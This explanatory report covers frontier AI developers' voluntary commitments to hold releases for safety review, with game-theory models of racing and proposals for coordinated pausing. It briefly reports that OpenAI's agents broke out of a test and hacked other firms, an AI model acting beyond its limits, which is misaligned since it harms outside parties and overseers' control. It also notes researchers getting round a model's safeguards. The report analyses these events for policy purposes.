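# Voluntary agreements among frontier AI developers to hold releases for safety review and share risk information

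## What the companies are being asked to coordinate

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that builds one. The main ones are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Since 2023, these and other companies have voluntarily promised to let outsiders test frontier models before release, and to tell each other and governments about dangers they find.

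Much of the argument concerns a review window, a fixed period before release during which the developer holds a model back so that people other than its builders can test it. But developers release models in stages, to different groups at different times. If an agreement does not specify which stage counts as release, a model can be in wide use for weeks before anyone outside the company has examined it.

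### From training to general release

Anthropic's models of early 2026 illustrate the stages well because the company published most of the dates. The early dates come from its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview.

Training has no clear end point. A developer trains a model on huge amounts of data, then trains it further to shape its behaviour, and staff save copies, called snapshots, along the way. Outside testers may get a snapshot that differs from the version customers eventually use. Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* raised this problem with the earliest industry promises, noting that nobody had said whether outside experts would see the model as it stood just before launch.

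The next stage is internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, often before any outsider has access. For Mythos Preview, this began on 24 February 2026. Anthropic was worried enough about the model's likely abilities that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour review before widespread internal use to check that the model would not damage the company's own systems. Because this review was internal, it does not count as a review window as defined above, but a review window could take place at the same point.

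Six weeks later, on 7 April, Anthropic gave the model to trusted partners, which are selected organisations that get a model before the general public. In tests, the model had independently found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic therefore offered it for defensive work only, to organisations that maintain important software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. By June the programme had grown from about 50 organisations to roughly 200, in more than 15 countries, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*.

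A model is generally released when any customer can use it, and Mythos Preview never was. On 9 June Anthropic released a newer model in two forms, which have the same weights (the numbers that training produces), according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Mythos 5 went to trusted partners with some safeguards lifted. Fable 5 went to everyone, with added classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect requests about hacking or dangerous biology and block them or pass them to a weaker model. In April, no existing safeguards had been good enough for a model of this class. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that the public version came less than three months later.

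A developer can reverse even a general release, at least if the model runs on computers it controls. On 12 June the US government put export controls on both models, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models, and because Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, it switched both off for everybody. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives 1 July as the date of Fable 5's return and reports that a new classifier blocks the researchers' technique in over 99% of cases. A developer that publishes its weights for anyone to download cannot withdraw them, so any review of an open model has to happen before release.

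A review window could go in any of the gaps between these stages. A window before internal deployment would catch a model that might damage its developer's own systems, but it would also delay the everyday staff use that reveals many problems. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, takes a middle position. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* explains that developers may give the government up to 30 days with a "covered frontier model", meaning one whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold, before other trusted partners get it. A window just before general release gives testers the most finished product, including its safeguards, but a couple of hundred organisations may already have the model by then. That last window is probably enough if the worry is criminal customers. It helps much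 less with theft of the weights or a model that misbehaves inside the company, since either can happen from the first day of internal use.

### The documents a developer publishes

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on which capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy. Some frameworks contain a competitor clause, which lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model without them.

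A risk report is a developer's account of the dangers its models and practices pose, written for the public, a government or other developers. A system card is narrower and describes the tests and known risks of the particular model it is published with. Anthropic publishes risk reports that cover all its models at the time, and uses each new system card to explain what the latest model changes.

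Anthropic notes that its decision against general release of Mythos Preview did not stem from the requirements of its scaling policy. The hold was a judgement call, and the policy would have allowed the company to decide the other way.

### Holding a model, pacing and stopping

People who want AI to "slow down" may be asking for very different things. Holding a release delays outside access to a finished model, but the developer can still use it internally and train the next one on schedule. Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast capabilities advance without stopping development, so it affects training as well. Stopping means that nobody trains more capable models, either temporarily or permanently.

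On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower improvement in AI capabilities but wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress" (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Within nine hours, Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had endorsed the idea (Berkowitz 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Berkowitz contrasted this with Senator Bernie Sanders's push to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal, and wondered whether the companies agreed on what "slow" means.

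Amodei explains pacing as giving companies enough time to align their models (make them behave as intended) and safeguard them, with outside evaluators to confirm it. In the same essay, he also asks for limits on the rate of unchecked progress, which delaying a release does not achieve by itself. A company could miss this second request if it read pacing as only a longer review window.

The gap between the two readings widens as AI does more AI research. Amodei's first reason for pacing is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build the next generation of AI. He thinks this has sped up progress drastically since roughly the summer of 2026. If he is right, staff can use a held model to build its successor while reviewers are still testing it. The hold would then make the public safer from that model for a while, but the models available to the public would fall further behind those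 the company has in-house.

The standard objection to slowing down is that Chinese developers will catch up. David Sacks, a former Trump official, was among those who raised it that weekend, and Amodei concedes part of it, saying that democracies can pace only as far as their lead over authoritarian states allows. The objection is a serious one to pacing, and a stronger one to a stop that China does not join. It seems weak against a review window of a few weeks, because the developer keeps training during the review.

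### Acting alone, with rivals or with a government

Anthropic acted alone when it withheld Mythos Preview. In his essay, Amodei promises another unilateral step, in which Anthropic would take in embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing access close to that of an employee. He named as an example METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models and had already examined Mythos 5's ability to do AI research. A company acting alone doesn't need anyone else's consent to make such a commitment or to abandon it.

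The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched in July 2023, is a standing venue for agreements between companies. Ee and O'Brien list among its aims identifying good safety practice and making standardised, independent tests possible. Companies also work together outside the Forum. After the June 2026 suspension, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners to draft a common severity scale for jailbreaks, which are techniques that get round a model's safeguards. Amodei warns, however, that some of the coordination that would matter most for pacing AI development is legally difficult and will need government support.

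The remaining possibility is for each company to make its own agreement with a government, which creates no obligations between the companies. In the United States the other party is usually the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that tests models by agreement with developers. Under its earlier name, the US AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 for access to models before and after release. Haven (2024) complained in *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* that the full text was not public and that the press release included no consequence for ignoring the results. Britain's counterpart is the UK AI Security Institute, which tested the hacking ability of Mythos 5 and the strength of the safeguards on its public version.

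The two texts that many companies signed, at the White House in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024, are closer to sets of separate, identically worded promises than to agreements between companies. No company's promise depends on whether the others keep theirs.

### What the companies promised in 2023 and 2024

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first set of promises in July 2023. The White House published the full text as *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies committed to "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems", which means deliberately trying to make a model fail or do harm. The tests were to cover help with biological and chemical weapons, hacking, control of physical equipment, a model's capacity to copy itself, and social harms such as bias. The companies also agreed to "work toward information sharing among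 companies and governments" about dangerous capabilities and attempts to circumvent safeguards, and to set up or join a forum for sharing it. They promised to publish a report with each significant new model, including its safety evaluations to the extent they could responsibly disclose them.

"Work toward" is a weak commitment. The testing promise is firmer, but Ee and O'Brien point out that the companies never said how red-team results would affect the decision to release, so a company could find a serious problem, document it and release the model anyway. The promises cover only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which, read literally, excludes a model that merely equals the best one on the market. The testing regime applies to "major public releases", which leaves out internal deployment and, arguably, a release to partners only, like that of Mythos Preview.

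The Seoul text is better on several of these points. Sixteen organisations agreed to it in May 2024, including Mistral AI of France, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, and Zhipu.ai of China. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as archived by AGORA, commits them to assess risks "across the AI lifecycle, including before deploying that model or system". They agree to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot bring its risks below those thresholds. Each was to publish a safety framework showing how it would do this by the next summit, in France. The text now covers models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, which closes the loophole for developers that only catch up with the leaders.

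The Seoul signatories tied test results to release, which the White House signatories had not done. But each company chooses its own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate", and judges for itself whether its safeguards are enough. It may also change its approach later if it publicly explains why. The companies made less progress on information sharing. They repeated the promise "to work toward information sharing" and added that they would give trusted actors, including their home governments, details too sensitive to publish, again "as appropriate".

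Neither text contains a review window. A company could keep to the letter of both and finish its tests the evening before launch.

### Main arrangements, 2023 to 2026

- July 2023: Seven companies make the White House commitments. Five days later, four of them launch the Frontier Model Forum.
- September 2023: Eight more companies join, as the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) records.
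- November 2023: At the Bletchley Park summit in Britain, four developers agree to open their systems to testing before deployment, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*.
- May 2024: Sixteen organisations make the Seoul commitments. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) notes further signatories by February 2025.
- August 2024: OpenAI and Anthropic sign testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute.
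- May 2026: Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI sign testing agreements with the US government, as reported in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).
- 2 June 2026: President Trump signs Executive Order 14409, which appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).
- August 2026: A White House meeting with the leading companies produces a voluntary framework for government review of frontier models, reported by Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*.
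- 12 September 2026: The heads of four leading developers endorse pacing.
- 29 September 2026: Trump and the leaders of six technology companies sign a voluntary accord at the White House, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Its formal name is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, as given by Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

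## Why a company gains by releasing early

A company that holds a finished model for review loses sales in the meantime, and a rival that releases first may keep the customers it wins. The rival has the same worry. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares this to the prisoner's dilemma because everybody may be safer if all the companies slow down, but any company that slows alone risks losing. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies made the same point in a petition, blaming "intense competitive pressure". The comparison is mostly right, but it depends on payoffs that nobody has measured, and different payoffs call for different agreements.

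### A single release

Suppose two companies, A and B, each have a new model ready. Each can hold its model for an agreed review or release it early, and neither knows what the other will do. The table gives made-up scores for how well A does in each case, counting profit, reputation and its own share of any harm. B has the same scores with the roles swapped.

| | B holds | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
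| **A holds** | R = 8 | S = 1 |
| **A rushes** | T = 10 | P = 4 |

In the usual notation, T is the temptation payoff for releasing alone, R is the reward when both companies hold, P is the punishment when both rush, and S is the "sucker's payoff" for holding alone.

If A expects B to hold, A gets 10 by rushing and 8 by holding. If A expects B to rush, A gets 4 by rushing and 1 by holding. A does better by rushing in both cases, and so does B. They therefore both rush and get 4 each, when they could have had 8 each if both had held. Promising beforehand to hold makes no difference, because A still prefers to rush after B has promised.

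A penalty of more than 2 points for rushing would make holding a company's best reply to a rival that holds, and a penalty of more than 3 would make holding best whatever the rival does. Gan (2026) points out in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that the White House accord of September 2026 has no such penalty.

### Repeated releases

Frontier developers release new models often, so a company that rushes today will face the same rival again soon. Suppose each company holds its releases for safety review as long as it believes the other has done the same, and rushes every release after it catches the other cheating. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger.

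Let d be the weight a company puts on the next round compared with this one. If d is 0.9, a point next round is worth 0.9 of a point now. An impatient company has a low d, and so does one that doubts there will be a next round. Let k be the number of rounds a company can cheat before its rival finds out.

A company that always holds gets R in every round, which adds up to R/(1−d). A company that cheats gets T for k rounds and P from then on, which adds up to

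[T(1−d^k) + P·d^k] / (1−d).

Holding is at least as good as cheating when R ≥ T(1−d^k) + P·d^k. Rearranging gives

d^k ≥ (T−R)/(T−P).

The numerator, 2, is what a company gains per round by cheating before its rival notices, and the denominator, 6, is how far its score drops afterwards. So d^k must be at least one third. This means d must be at least about 0.33 if the rival notices after one round, 0.69 if it takes three rounds, and 0.83 if it takes six.

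For a company with a discount factor (d) of 0.5, holding in every round is worth 16. Cheating is worth 14 if the rival notices after one round, so the company holds. If the rival takes three rounds to notice, cheating is worth 18.5 and the company cheats, even though its discount factor and the payoffs in each round are the same.

The time it takes rivals to detect a broken promise probably varies a lot between the promises in one agreement. Rivals see an early public launch the same day, so k is about 1. They may not learn for several releases that a company cut its tests short, or that its staff were already using a model it had promised to keep from them. Promises about testing and internal use therefore need better checks or more patient companies.

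Meeting the formula's condition makes it possible for companies to keep holding releases, but doesn't guarantee that they will. Two companies that each expect the other to rush will both keep rushing. Under a grim trigger, one false accusation ends the cooperation for good. With more than two companies, the least patient one may be enough to break the agreement.

### When one release could decide everything

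The threat of punishment can keep companies holding releases only if they expect to compete again. If both companies know that a certain release is the last one that matters, neither can punish the other afterwards, so both rush. Because they will rush that release anyway, neither gains by holding the one before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier release.

Companies don't know when the last round will be, but suspecting that it is close has a similar effect. If a company thinks there is a 40% chance that this release settles the contest, its d can't be above 0.6. That is high enough if the other companies detect cheating after one round, but too low if detection takes three. A decisive release also raises the temptation to cheat. If T is 50 instead of 10, the fraction becomes 42/46, so d has to be at least 0.91 even with detection after one round.

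In 2026, many people in the industry expect AI to build its own successors soon, and a company that believes this may well see the next few releases as decisive. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the approach to artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) as a race between two identical players who each try to get there first and share the risk of catastrophe. This model fits the United States and China better than it fits half a dozen companies.

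### When both companies would rather hold

The game changes if releasing alone is worth 6 instead of 10, perhaps because an accident caused by a badly tested model could ruin the company that released it. If its rival holds, A now gets 8 by holding and 6 by rushing. If its rival rushes, A still gets 1 by holding and 4 by rushing. This is an assurance game, in which each company wants to hold if the other does.

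Whether A should hold here depends on how likely it thinks B is to hold. If A puts that probability at p, its expected payoff is 8p + 1(1−p) from holding and 6p + 4(1−p) from releasing, so it should hold when p is at least 0.6. An agreement can therefore succeed without any penalty if it gives each company good evidence that the others are holding.

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) list five conditions that favour cooperation, four of which correspond to the four scores. Shared upside means a high R, and shared downside means a low P. Low exposure means that holding alone doesn't hurt much, so S is not too low, and low advantage means a modest T. The fifth condition, high trust, corresponds to a high p. They suggest correcting developers who overestimate how much their interests conflict, and making sure each developer knows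 that the others also understand the risks.

Low exposure is the easiest condition for a drafter to affect, for example by letting a company end its hold as soon as a rival launches. If that raises S from 1 to 3 in the assurance game, A needs to be only 33% confident that B will hold, instead of 60%. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the condition for cooperation doesn't depend on S, so the same exit right would do little to stop a company that wants to cheat.

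Whether real companies are in the first game or the second depends largely on how much winning is worth. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models this with two countries. A country gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 1−W if it loses safely, where W is the winner's advantage. If W is small, coming second is nearly as good as coming first, so there is little reason to take risks. Racing also helps less when progress is hard to predict. If two countries start level and one races while the other pauses, the paper's formula gives the racing country about a 73% chance of winning when the measure of technological uncertainty is 0.15, and about 57% when it is 0.5.

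### What the racing models add

In an early formal model of AI racing by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2016), developers choose only once how careful to be, and the advantage of finishing first can lead them to sacrifice safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can change speed at any time and respond to each other.

In the model, a firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. A safety threshold, which represents things like the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed speed, slower than the firms can advance. Once the more advanced firm passes the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms care only about profits, so any concern for the public would make restraint easier than it is in the model.

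The outcome depends on how dangerous it is to be above the threshold. If the danger is low, the firms race, and keeping pace with safety ("pacing") is not an equilibrium. If the danger is high, always racing is not an equilibrium, because a firm whose rival never slows can gain by slowing down for a while. In between, both racing and pacing are equilibria, much as in the assurance game, and the firms may get stuck in the worse one. Fudenberg and Koh give an example from this middle range in which the leader slows down until its rival catches up, even though the rival never slows. The leader ends up with about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start. That small loss is enough to keep it racing, although both firms would do better if both slowed down.

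In the basic model, firms see each other's progress immediately. Fudenberg and Koh show that, unless the danger is very high, a grim trigger can then sustain pacing whenever both firms prefer permanent pacing to permanent racing. The simple formula above gives the same answer, because when k is zero, d^k is 1 and the condition holds for any d as long as R is at least P.

They then add a delay between building a model and deploying it, during which the rival can't see the model. At moderate levels of danger, companies can then sustain pacing only if the delay is short enough, because a long one lets a company that cheats build a large lead before anyone reacts. Holding a model for review lengthens this delay, so it could make cheating on pace more attractive. The obvious remedy is for companies to tell each other, or an outside body, what they are holding and roughly how capable it is.

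Gan's paper is about speed of development rather than release dates, but it gives some idea of how much racing could affect the timeline and the risk. Three labs each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three stand to gain, and a lab that arrives earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize. In the main scenario, labs that race spend 50% of their computing power on this research. They go from AI that automates software engineering for AI to AI that outperforms top human experts in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises the labs' joint gain, the same progress takes 69 months and the chance falls to 6%. If the rule can add at most a year, the chance is 47%.

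These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that the labs would choose to spend 50%. The model is more informative about how the incentives work. A lab in the race accepts another month of delay only if that month reduces the cumulative hazard by at least 8.3 percentage points, while under a common rule 0.25 points is enough. Of the difference, 7.5 points come from the contest for the prize and another 0.5 from each lab counting only its own third of the danger it creates.

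Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge to go at the common pace would not hold, because each lab would gain by speeding up again. Gan also concludes that safety requirements alone achieve less than they seem to. Making every lab spend 25% of its computing power on safety, up from 5%, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 54%, but the labs respond by raising their capability research from 50% to 75%. Gan expects the White House accord to have the same effect, since it audits safety but does not limit speed.

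In Gan's main scenario, the chance of catastrophe rises from 53% with two competing labs to 81% with four. It falls if every lab publishes all its capability findings immediately, because none can then get ahead and all slow to the common pace. Gan admits that real companies publish late, keep some research private and have foreign competitors who would also read the results.

The model leaves out the most immediate reason to launch early, because it doesn't include sales to customers during the race in what the labs are trying to maximise. Holding a release for a few weeks is also a much smaller sacrifice than slowing research for years, so it may be easier to sustain.

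*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models a developer deciding who gets a new AI model and when, while attackers and defenders of computer systems compete. Giving both sides the same AI model leaves defenders no better off, but releasing it to defenders first gives them a protective lead, and the developer chooses to do this. The capability estimates come from a panel of language models, which is thin evidence. Still, the result suggests that a company may want to release to trusted partners first for its own reasons, without any agreement.

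### The pressures in 2026

For Anthropic and OpenAI, part of the gain from releasing early (T in the game) comes from the stock market. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that both companies were heading for share offerings that could break records, although OpenAI said it would not go public this year while it continued its safety work. A company about to sell shares has to show investors growth, and a late flagship model makes that harder. The pressure extends well beyond these two companies. According to Axios, about 40% of the stock market and a record one third of American wealth are tied to AI.

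Safety work also has running costs. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" from new security measures after the company's own AI agents broke out of a test and hacked other firms. OpenAI's new monitoring system uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. A rival that doesn't monitor its models can use that computing power for customers or training.

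Leads at the frontier are short, which makes each week more valuable. Anthropic publicly released a Mythos-class model nine weeks after it announced Mythos Preview. On 7 August, four months after that announcement, OpenAI decided that its unreleased Astra model might have reached OpenAI's highest danger level for hacking. The two companies use different tests, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests a lead of months at most. A 30-day window would take up about half of the nine weeks between Anthropic's announcement and its public release.

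Companies outside an agreement put pressure on those inside it. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the accord. Amazon and Microsoft signed the 2023 White House commitments but not this accord, although Microsoft has a separate testing agreement with the US government. No Chinese developer signed it either. Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, are some months behind the best American ones, and Axios describes them as closing the gap.

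In the game, an outsider can make an agreement hard to keep even if A and B trust each other completely. Suppose a third company takes customers worth 3 points from each of them while both hold. R falls from 8 to 5, and if the other scores stay the same, (T−R)/(T−P) rises from 0.33 to 0.83. With detection after three rounds, d has to be at least 0.94. How much an outsider can take depends on how far behind it is and how long the hold lasts. A and B should lose few customers in a four-week hold if the outsider is six months behind, and considerably more if it is ready to launch.

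Governments add to the pressure. ABC News lists pushback from President Trump among the obstacles to slowing down and says the White House doesn't want the United States to lose its edge over China. A company that holds back a model may therefore have to defend the delay to the federal government as well as to its investors.

### What the companies' own policies say about rivals

The three leading developers have all written rivals into their safety frameworks, but in quite different ways.

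The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has the clearest competitor clause. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that a rival has released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, it may lower the safeguards it requires for that kind of danger. To do so, it must judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, keep its protections stronger than the rival's, and offer evidence that they are.

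Less visibly, the same document also has OpenAI's internal safety advisers consider the baseline risk from other companies' models when they decide whether a model's safeguards are good enough. The three conditions don't apply to that step. This may all change soon, since Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI is rewriting the framework.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, has no separate clause about rivals. Google decides whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable partly by considering what other public models can already do and how well protected they are. If they are similarly capable and have few safeguards, Google reasons, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". The passage doesn't require Google to confirm the facts rigorously, announce that it has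 relied on them or stay safer than the rival. Google can make a similar comparison when it judges whether its protection against model theft is adequate.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out when rivals' behaviour obliges Anthropic to be more careful. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until "we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If it has strong evidence that all its close competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until it can too. Both commitments cover only "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff or that come with a dramatic speed-up in AI progress. The policy does not promise a delay in a close race against a rival with weak safeguards, the case that matters most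 here, though Anthropic says it would still strongly consider a pause.

Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic had committed to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped this commitment in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". In the policy itself, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. That could be true, but Anthropic is competing with those developers and so has an interest in believing it. Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it describes has not yet arisen.

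The policies differ most in practice when nobody knows how safe a rival's model is, which is probably the usual case. OpenAI can't use its competitor clause without confirmation, so it keeps its safeguards in place. Anthropic can't show that either of its conditions for delay applies, so it is free to go ahead, while Google makes a judgement.

These clauses make it easier for a company to join an agreement, because it knows it won't have to keep holding back a release while a rival takes its customers. They also tie each company's safeguards to the worst behaviour in the industry. If every developer adopted OpenAI's wording, one company's careless release could let all the others lower their safeguards to just above that company's level. The condition about overall risk might stop them, but each company would judge for itself whether it had met that condition.

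### The "race to the top"

Amodei (2026) thinks competition can also push companies towards safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he describes the "race to the top" as showing that responsible practices are possible and using market-like forces to get other companies to adopt them. He says it doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

Amodei's main example is recruitment. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. When a candidate accepts, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic because of this practice. Once a few have done so, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in it. He sees similar effects with customers and the media.

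In the game, this moves points from a company that rushes to one that holds. If the talent and goodwill transferred are worth more than 2 points, T falls below R and the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game. Above 3 points, holding is the better choice even against a rival that rushes. So the argument could work in principle, without any company having to sign an agreement.

The evidence for the recruiting story is weak. It comes from Amodei himself, who gives no figures and doesn't say which practices other companies copied. Many safety practices cost little to adopt, but holding a flagship model for a month is expensive, and a rival might prefer to lose a few recruits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the recruiting story but argues that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise whatever Anthropic is proud of, so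 other companies may get a false idea of what attracts people.

Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, has a more basic objection. Anthropic has to stay near the front to lead by example, so it is racing towards superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) as well as towards better practices, and it draws others into both races. This might be a good trade if the resulting safety standard were high enough, but Mowshowitz thinks it is a bad one because Anthropic's current standard is "woefully inadequate".

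Amodei concedes part of this. He writes that the strategy works better for the leading company, but that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and he adds in a footnote that a company that is behind can also pull others up, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz takes this as a reason not to insist on first place. It also suggests that Anthropic could delay a release by a few weeks for a review without losing much of its influence on other companies.

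## Choosing the form of the agreement

Signing an agreement can give a company more to lose by releasing early or help rivals notice sooner if it does, but its reasons to do so remain. The strength of these effects depends on who can start a hold, which companies the hold binds and what happens to a company that ignores it.

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023), published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, describes one procedure and four ways to organise it, from public pressure to law. This scheme covers most of the options. Most of the proposals that AI companies and their staff made in 2026 resemble one of the four, but usually omit part of it.

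### Coordinated pausing

Unlike a review window, coordinated pausing leaves developers alone until a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software flaws or helping to design a biological weapon. It then affects the developer's rivals as well. The steps are:

1. Developers or outside testers evaluate each frontier model for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and doesn't release it. The developer also stops work on similar models, restricts access to any that customers already use, and publishes no related research.
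3. The other developers hear about the failure and pause work on their own similar models.
4. The developer isolates the failed model, finds out why it failed, tries to make it safer and adds controls, such as a staged release.
5. Work resumes when the model reaches a safety threshold. Alaga and Schuett suggest setting this higher than the threshold that triggered the pause, with harder and more varied tests.

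This goes well beyond holding a release because training stops too, though only temporarily and only for models like the one that failed. Participants also couldn't publish the weights of frontier models, because published weights can't be withdrawn.

Alaga and Schuett don't say what counts as failing or which models count as similar, and how disruptive the scheme would be depends heavily on both. If "similar" means trained with about as much computing power, one failed test could make every frontier developer pause, but if it means built with the same architecture and data, rivals might never have to.

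In a survey of 51 experts, 93% agreed that labs should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The experts were probably supporting a pause by a company because of its own model, which is much easier to accept than a pause because of another company's model.

### Who starts the pause and who enforces it

Voluntary pausing is the loosest version, in which developers make no promises. They publish their test results before release, outsiders raise concerns, and each company decides whether to pause and for how long. A company that carries on despite concerns risks bad publicity and perhaps a whistleblower. This version is the easiest to set up, and it can adapt quickly if models turn out more or less dangerous than expected. But a developer that runs its own tests can design them so that its models pass, and one that fears public criticism can publish less. Alaga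 and Schuett rank this version below all the others. Anthropic's hold on Mythos Preview was a voluntary pause, and it placed no obligation on anyone else. The Seoul commitments are only slightly firmer, since each signatory sets and applies its own thresholds.

Under a pausing agreement, the developers sign a contract with each other. An outside auditor tests their models, but a company whose model fails has to tell the others itself. They all then pause and decide together when to resume. The companies monitor one another, an independent arbitrator settles disputes, and a company that keeps going pays a penalty under the contract.

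That penalty may not be enough. Courts in many countries can't easily make a company do what it promised, so a rich developer could pay the penalty and carry on. Alaga and Schuett suggest tying penalties to revenue. In the made-up game above, a company will hold its release when its rival does only if the penalty for breaking the agreement is more than 2 points. A company could also keep quiet about a failed test for several releases, so the contract should probably require the auditor to report failures directly. Competition law may also forbid such a contract between rivals, in which case each company could make its promise to the Frontier Model Forum instead, as a condition of membership.

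With a mutual auditor, each developer signs a separate contract with the same testing organisation. The auditor writes and runs the tests, tells every participant when a model fails, and decides when work can resume. Because it has access to the models, it can also check to some extent whether companies have paused. A company that ignores the auditor still only breaks a contract, but rivals should find out much faster than if the company had to report itself.

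Alaga and Schuett think this version comes closest to being both useful and achievable. The main obstacle is that companies would have to let an outside auditor make decisions that could cost them billions of dollars. In 2023 Alaga and Schuett could name only one organisation able to do this work, ARC Evals (now METR). Letting each company choose its own auditor would be easier to negotiate, but the auditors might disagree about what counts as dangerous, and a company that had fallen behind might want to trigger a pause so it could catch up.

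In the last version, the law requires a developer whose model fails an external auditor's tests to pause and notify a regulator, which alerts the other developers. The regulator can investigate and impose fines, and it decides, on the auditor's advice, when work resumes. A law binds even companies that would not sign a voluntary agreement, and this is the only version in which a democratic government takes part in the decision. Alaga and Schuett want developers to eventually be bound by such a law, but they worry that legislation takes time, that companies will lobby for weak rules, and that a government friendly to the industry may not want its regulator to enforce them.

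If one company's failed test can pause every company, a leading company could be tempted to fake a failure to hold back its rivals. The proposed remedy is to run tests openly and protect whistleblowers, because several teams would have to keep quiet about a faked failure. A pause also has to slow research as well as releases. If companies keep improving their methods on smaller models during the pause, capabilities could jump as soon as it ends.

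Alaga and Schuett admit that they have no empirical evidence for the benefits of the scheme, and one of their assumptions is less plausible now. They thought the worry about China was overblown partly because Chinese companies had less reason to build frontier models. Chinese models are now only months behind, so American companies could still pause for a few weeks without falling behind, but an open-ended pause looks much riskier than it did in 2023.

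### Testing models like aircraft

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei argued that transparency rules, which Anthropic had supported until then, were no longer enough. He wanted governments to regulate frontier models as they regulate airliners. A qualified third party would test every model above a certain amount of computing power for four risks: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block or reverse a release, with protections against political favouritism.

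This proposal is close to the legal version of coordinated pausing, except that a failed test would stop only one company's release while its rivals carried on with similar models. That makes it much easier to enact, but it leaves the race between companies mostly as it was.

### The employees' letter

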